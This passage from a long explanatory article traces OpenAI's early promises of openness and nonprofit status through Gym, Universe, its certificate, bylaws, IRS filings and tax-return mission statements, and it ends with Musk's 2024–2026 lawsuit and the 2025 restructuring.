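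**One agent for many games.** OpenAI aimed to train a single agent to solve every game in the first version of its metric. The founders described games as varied "virtual mini-worlds" and credited DeepMind, the rival Musk feared, with pioneering work on them. The goal was difficult because agents did not carry skills from one task to another. That December, Scientific American (2016) reprinted an article noting that a network could quickly learn its way through one maze but could not apply that knowledge to another. In the article, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo said, "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost."

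OpenAI's best-known success with games, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions at *Dota 2* in 2019, but it played only that game. A later agent learned *Minecraft* from videos of people playing and used an ordinary keyboard and mouse, which OpenAI called a step towards general computer-using agents.

### Gym, the papers and Universe

OpenAI had released Gym on 27 April, eight weeks before the technical goals post. The Next Web's *Elon Musk's OpenAI wants you to train your AI bots* (2016) treated it as the first step towards keeping the promise to share research. OpenAI built Gym to speed up its own work and hoped it would fix two problems for everyone. Existing collections of tasks were too limited, and small differences in how researchers set up a task made their results hard to compare. The first version included Atari games, simulated robots, the board game Go, and exercises such as adding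 long numbers and reversing sequences.

Gym contains environments but no agents, so OpenAI was giving away the tasks and leaving other people to write the learning programs. It decided against an ordinary leaderboard because someone can tune a program to one task without the program learning anything general. Instead, it asked users to write up their methods and link to their code so that others could reproduce the results.

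Oracle's *Gym*, a licensing notice for a later version, reproduces the software's MIT licence, with a 2016 copyright in OpenAI's name. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the notice. Altman had described much the same terms to Levy. But the robot tasks ran on MuJoCo, a proprietary physics program that offered only free trials, and OpenAI did not release free alternatives until May 2017. OpenAI has since lost interest in Gym, but the Farama Foundation maintains a successor under the same licence and released *gymnasium 1.3.0* (2026) in April.

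OpenAI also published steadily through the year. Timelines Wiki lists these papers and posts, among others:

| Date in 2016 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 25 February | A way to make neural networks train faster |
| 25 May | More robust training for programs that classify text |
| 16 June | An introduction to generative models, which learn to produce data such as images |
| 28 July | A call for people to work on problems OpenAI considered important |
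| 29 August | The computing set-up OpenAI used for its experiments |
| 18 October | Learning from sensitive data without exposing it |
| 14 November | Testing generative models, with code for the tests |

The July post is the best evidence that OpenAI shared plans as well as results. It described projects OpenAI wanted to start, including a program that could win programming competitions, AI defences against hackers, and a way to detect whether another organisation had made an AI breakthrough and was keeping it secret.

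OpenAI shared less about its business dealings. In September, according to e-mails that Timelines Wiki summarises, Altman told Musk that Microsoft was offering $60 million of computing for $10 million. Musk objected to a condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products, and Microsoft dropped the condition. The companies announced a partnership in November, but the negotiations became public only years later, when the e-mails did.

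The largest release, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), came on 5 December. It was a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" on games, websites and other programs. It supplied the single format that the living metric needed, in which every agent saw the pixels on a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. An agent could therefore, in principle, use any program a person could, without access to the program's source code. OpenAI offered about a thousand Flash games, only 100 of which came with a reward, and 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a button to answering an e-mail.

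Universe was less open than Gym. The games belonged to other companies, and OpenAI distributed or used them with permission. OpenAI released the agent's side of the software as open source, along with a starter agent that Ecosyste.ms' *universe-starter-agent* lists under the MIT licence. People could download working packages of the side that ran the games, but OpenAI left its source code for a later release. The launch post counted *Grand Theft Auto V* as part of the release, but the code page for OpenAI's *Universe* listed a finished version of that game as not yet included.

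Universe did not work well. Games kept running while the agent was choosing an action, and most scores had to be read off the screen with an image-recognition program. In 2018 OpenAI blamed real-time running and unreliable screen reading for its failure to get good results, and replaced Universe with a new set of older console games.

At the launch, OpenAI promised a benchmark for transferring skills between tasks "in upcoming weeks". The closest match, the *Sonic* contest, came 16 months later. Practice on other levels nearly doubled one algorithm's performance on new ones. People still did much better, even though they had only two hours of general practice and one hour on each new level, compared with about 18 hours per level for the algorithms.

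### The governance promise

The firmest commitment in the June post was about governance. The founders wrote that they were still settling how OpenAI would be governed and "will share our thoughts on that later this year". Unlike the sentence about plans and capabilities, this one uses "will" and includes a deadline.

OpenAI appears to have missed it. Timelines Wiki, which aims to include most of OpenAI's blog posts, lists no statement on governance for 2016. Its editors could have overlooked a short notice, but a substantial account of who controlled OpenAI would probably have attracted attention.

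The New Yorker ran a long profile of Altman in its issue of 10 October, as SFist (2016) reported. In a passage that Marcus reproduces in *Sam Altman, then and now*, Altman said OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He explained that if he were not involved, he would want to know why those involved got to decide what happened to him. The New Atlantis recounts that he had been reading James Madison's notes on the convention that wrote the US constitution.

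This idea was much more ambitious than anything in the June post, but it lacked the details of a plan, such as who could vote, what the board could decide and when the elections would take place. One founder's remark to a magazine only loosely fits "share our thoughts", and it did not explain how OpenAI was governed in 2016. The New Atlantis doubted that the scheme could work, because public deliberation is slow and people cannot deliberate well about a technology they have not yet seen. OpenAI never held the elections. In 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, asked, "What happened to the wide swaths of the world?"

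Details of OpenAI's governance emerged gradually after that. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed in March 2017 that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board as part of its $30 million grant and oversee safety and governance with one other member. In early 2018, when Musk left the board, OpenAI named the remaining members and said it would set out its principles "in the coming months".

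It did so in the Charter, which Plushcap, a site that tracks technology companies' blogs, dates to 9 April 2018, more than 15 months after the deadline. OpenAI described the Charter as the product of two years' refinement. That work would have started at about the time of the June post, so the founders may well have been thinking about these questions without publishing the results. The Charter set out principles for pursuing the mission but did not explain how OpenAI chose its board or who could remove its members.

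## The promises in legal filings and in court

A blog post is not usually a contract, because readers give nothing in exchange for it, so OpenAI was free to go back on most of what it had posted. A post can still help a court work out what a donor understood when giving money. The documents a charity files with the government have more force. Its certificate of incorporation creates the corporation and sets out the purposes its money must serve. If the directors use the money for anything else, a state attorney general can go to court, though ordinary members of the public generally can't. A charity also describes its work in tax filings to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can take away its tax exemption if the work stops being charitable.

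### The certificate and the bylaws

OpenAI filed its certificate in Delaware on 8 December 2015, the day Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening. In it, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI. It added that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A copy of the certificate is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's attorney general.

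The founders therefore used the term "open source" in a legal document three days before they published an announcement without it. But "seek" requires only an attempt, and "when applicable" is even vaguer. It could mean whenever contracts allow a release, whenever outsiders could use the software, or whenever the directors think a release would do more good than harm. The certificate doesn't specify which meaning applies or who decides, so in practice the board decides. The clause also doesn't cover "all" technology, so OpenAI could release Gym, withhold GPT-4 and argue that it had complied. A board that never considered releasing anything would find it harder to argue that it had sought to.

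The certificate's strictest promise is in its fifth article, which limits who may gain from OpenAI's assets. It is much stricter than the loose promise about openness. OpenAI declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes and barred any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use. A charity under this rule may still pay reasonable salaries, sell things at a fair price and own a company. It may also keep all its code secret, provided the code serves the charity's purposes.

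Altman's November 2015 e-mail to Musk, which OpenAI published in 2024, had outlined a further safeguard, a board veto over releasing dangerous technology. The eleven-page bylaws (the corporation's internal rules) that OpenAI adopted on 4 January 2016 contain no such clause, though they cover details as small as how many hours' notice a director must have of a meeting. It is not known why the founders left the clause out, or whether they put anything similar into researchers' employment contracts, as Altman had also planned.

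Even without Altman's clause, the board could have stopped any release it knew about, because the bylaws put it in charge of all of OpenAI's activities. The clause would have required staff to ask the board before releasing anything.

The bylaws also settled how OpenAI would be governed, which the founders said in June 2016 they were still working out. The directors were the corporation's only members. They elected the board each year, could remove one another without giving a reason, and alone could amend the bylaws. The board could have one to seven directors. These rules, which gave the public no vote, had been in force for nine months when Altman talked to The New Yorker that October about letting much of the world elect representatives.

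California's attorney general received the bylaws on 28 August 2017. OpenAI should have registered within thirty days of receiving its first assets in January 2016, so it was about a year and a half late.

### The application for tax exemption

OpenAI applied to the IRS for tax exemption on 1 September 2016. The IRS approved the application on 3 November and backdated the exemption to the day of incorporation. The Associated Press obtained the application from OpenAI in 2024 and published extracts, which contain OpenAI's firmest known promises of openness.

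OpenAI told the IRS that it would "regularly release its research results on its website" and share its software "under open source software licenses". It intended to make its research freely available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis", which would rule out favouring paying partners. In the announcement nine months earlier, the founders had only encouraged researchers to publish. The published extracts from the IRS filing don't include an exception for dangerous discoveries, although Sutskever and Brockman had discussed exceptions on Reddit in January.

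OpenAI also said in the application that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". In the announcement, however, it expected to work with companies to deploy new technologies. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the founders thought the companies would make the products. OpenAI opened its for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022.

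OpenAI also said that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. This doesn't conflict with the promise of open-source licences, because the owner of a program can let everyone use it and still own it. Ownership became important later, when OpenAI moved work into its for-profit arm.

The phrases "does not plan" and "intends" describe the founders' intentions in September 2016. If they were sincere, they did not mislead the IRS by later changing their plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical and that OpenAI had to report later changes on its annual returns, which it had done. He saw nothing wrong with the IRS approving the charity before anyone had proposed its present structure.

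OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that the organisation's mission and goals had stayed constant, though how it pursued them had changed with the technology. She said OpenAI now believed the best way to fulfil the mission was to develop products that help people solve problems, many of them free, and that commercial partnerships had helped. Her reply is consistent with the goal of benefiting humanity, which is broad enough to fit almost any business plan, but less consistent with the early promises of openness. Brockman had told Reddit users that everything except the mission was a tactic, but OpenAI told the IRS that regularly sharing research with the public "is central to the mission", which would make sharing part of what OpenAI says has never changed.

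### The mission statement on the tax returns

Each year a US charity files a return called Form 990, which includes a short statement of its mission or most significant activities. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's statements for 2016 to 2024. The table lists the years in which Willison found a change.

| Return for | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI and spread its benefits; build AI in a larger community and "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
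| 2018 | Drops the sentence about the larger community and sharing |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI; instead of helping the world build safe AI, it will develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" |

The 2016 statement combines the goal sentence from the announcement with two sentences from the technical goals post. OpenAI added the word "openly" to the latter, which makes it harder to argue that sharing with a few chosen partners would have been enough. OpenAI used nearly the same text in its California registration in August 2017. "Openly" was gone from the return for 2018, the year OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected to reduce its traditional publishing.

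OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return much longer. It appeared on every tax return through 2023, when the for-profit arm had been taking outside money for four years. Dropping it in 2024 made the statement match the business but probably didn't change what OpenAI was allowed to do.

Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on 17 November 2025. Its mission line no longer includes the word "safely", but its description of the year's work still has the phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity".

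Willison notes that the IRS can use the mission statement to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. But the statement isn't a promise to any particular person, and editing it does not amend the certificate. The word "openly" therefore gave the public no right to OpenAI's code, and shortening the statement did not free OpenAI's assets from charitable use.

### Musk's lawsuit

In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California. Donors ordinarily cannot sue a charity over how it later behaves, so much depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The recipient of property in such a trust has a legal duty to use it for the particular charitable purpose it was given for. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, treated whether a trust existed as the central question.

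According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk claimed he gave OpenAI money on the conditions that it be open source and remain a nonprofit. He alleged that Altman and Brockman broke the trust and enriched themselves by moving OpenAI's intellectual property and employees into a for-profit company, and that Microsoft, which invested $13 billion, helped them. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust.

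Musk's best evidence on the nonprofit term was a set of messages he exchanged with Altman in 2015. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk answered that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman told him he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. The messages show that Musk cared about the structure and that Altman knew it, but the quoted parts contain no promise about how long it would last.

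Musk's conduct also weakened the claim. Before the launch, he had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit, and in September 2017 he registered a for-profit company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, as a possible new home for OpenAI. In a court filing, he quoted himself as saying on a call that month that he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces longer notes of the call, in which he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a company. He did say the nonprofit should continue to exist in some form.

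Brockman's private journal was more awkward for OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (The founders used "B-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He thought that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says he was considering a new set of commitments Musk had demanded, including two more board seats, which he and Sutskever never accepted. The surrounding notes support this. But Brockman also wrote that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. The journal is better evidence of bad faith in 2017 than of any conditions on gifts in 2015.

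The other term, that OpenAI be open source, was weaker. The certificate required OpenAI only to seek to open-source technology, and Musk had replied "Yup" when Sutskever told him in January 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. The statements in the tax application were much firmer, but OpenAI made them to the IRS, not to Musk. The bylaws didn't help him either, since OpenAI kept "complete control and discretion over the use of all contributions" unless the board resolved otherwise, though another provision allowed for the possibility that some funds might be subject to a charitable trust.

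In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as finding the founders' e-mails "highly suggestive" but the existence of a trust "a toss-up". OpenAI (2025) later asked her to decide the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing to sue and that there was no trust for him to enforce. She found the evidence unclear and sent the claim to trial.

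The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said no evidence showed that Musk had restricted his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. The time limit on the trust claim was three years, so the claim could fail because of events he knew about, or should have known about, before August 2021. Musk said he had realised what was happening only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. Eddy argued that any trust had ended in September 2020, when his contributions stopped, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

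On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously with OpenAI about the time limit. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, saying substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft.

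No court has therefore decided whether the founders made Musk a binding promise of openness or permanent nonprofit status, or whether OpenAI broke one. The trial didn't test the promise of safe AI either, because the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He was right that the jury had not cleared OpenAI on the merits, but he might have lost on them too. In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) cites a colleague's view during the trial that most legal analysts considered Musk's case weak.

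Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because when a time limit runs out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. It is unclear whether an appeal is under way as of December 2026.

### What the 2025 restructuring left

The verdict left OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring in place. The for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The original nonprofit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation. Its one-sentence mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, does not mention open source or sharing research.

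OpenAI calls the Foundation the "controlling" nonprofit. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion. By the trial the figure was roughly $200 billion and the whole company was worth about $852 billion, so the Foundation owns a little under a quarter of it. An owner that size can't normally outvote the others, so the Foundation's control depends on special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors.

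OpenAI responds to the accusation that its leaders looted a charity mainly by pointing to the size of the nonprofit's stake. At the end of 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and reported total assets of $14.7 million, which plainly did not include its interest in the business at market value. It is now one of the richest nonprofits in the world. But the certificate's ban on private benefit does not depend on how rich the charity becomes. If the nonprofit gave up intellectual property and control for less than they were worth, private investors gained at its expense, however large its remaining share. The jury never had to consider whether the exchange was fair, though Musk's lawyers emphasized Brockman's stake, worth about $30 billion.

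Eddy told the jurors that two state attorneys general oversee the Foundation's use of its assets. Unlike Musk, those officials could enforce the Foundation's charitable purposes without having to prove that a donor had attached terms to a gift.
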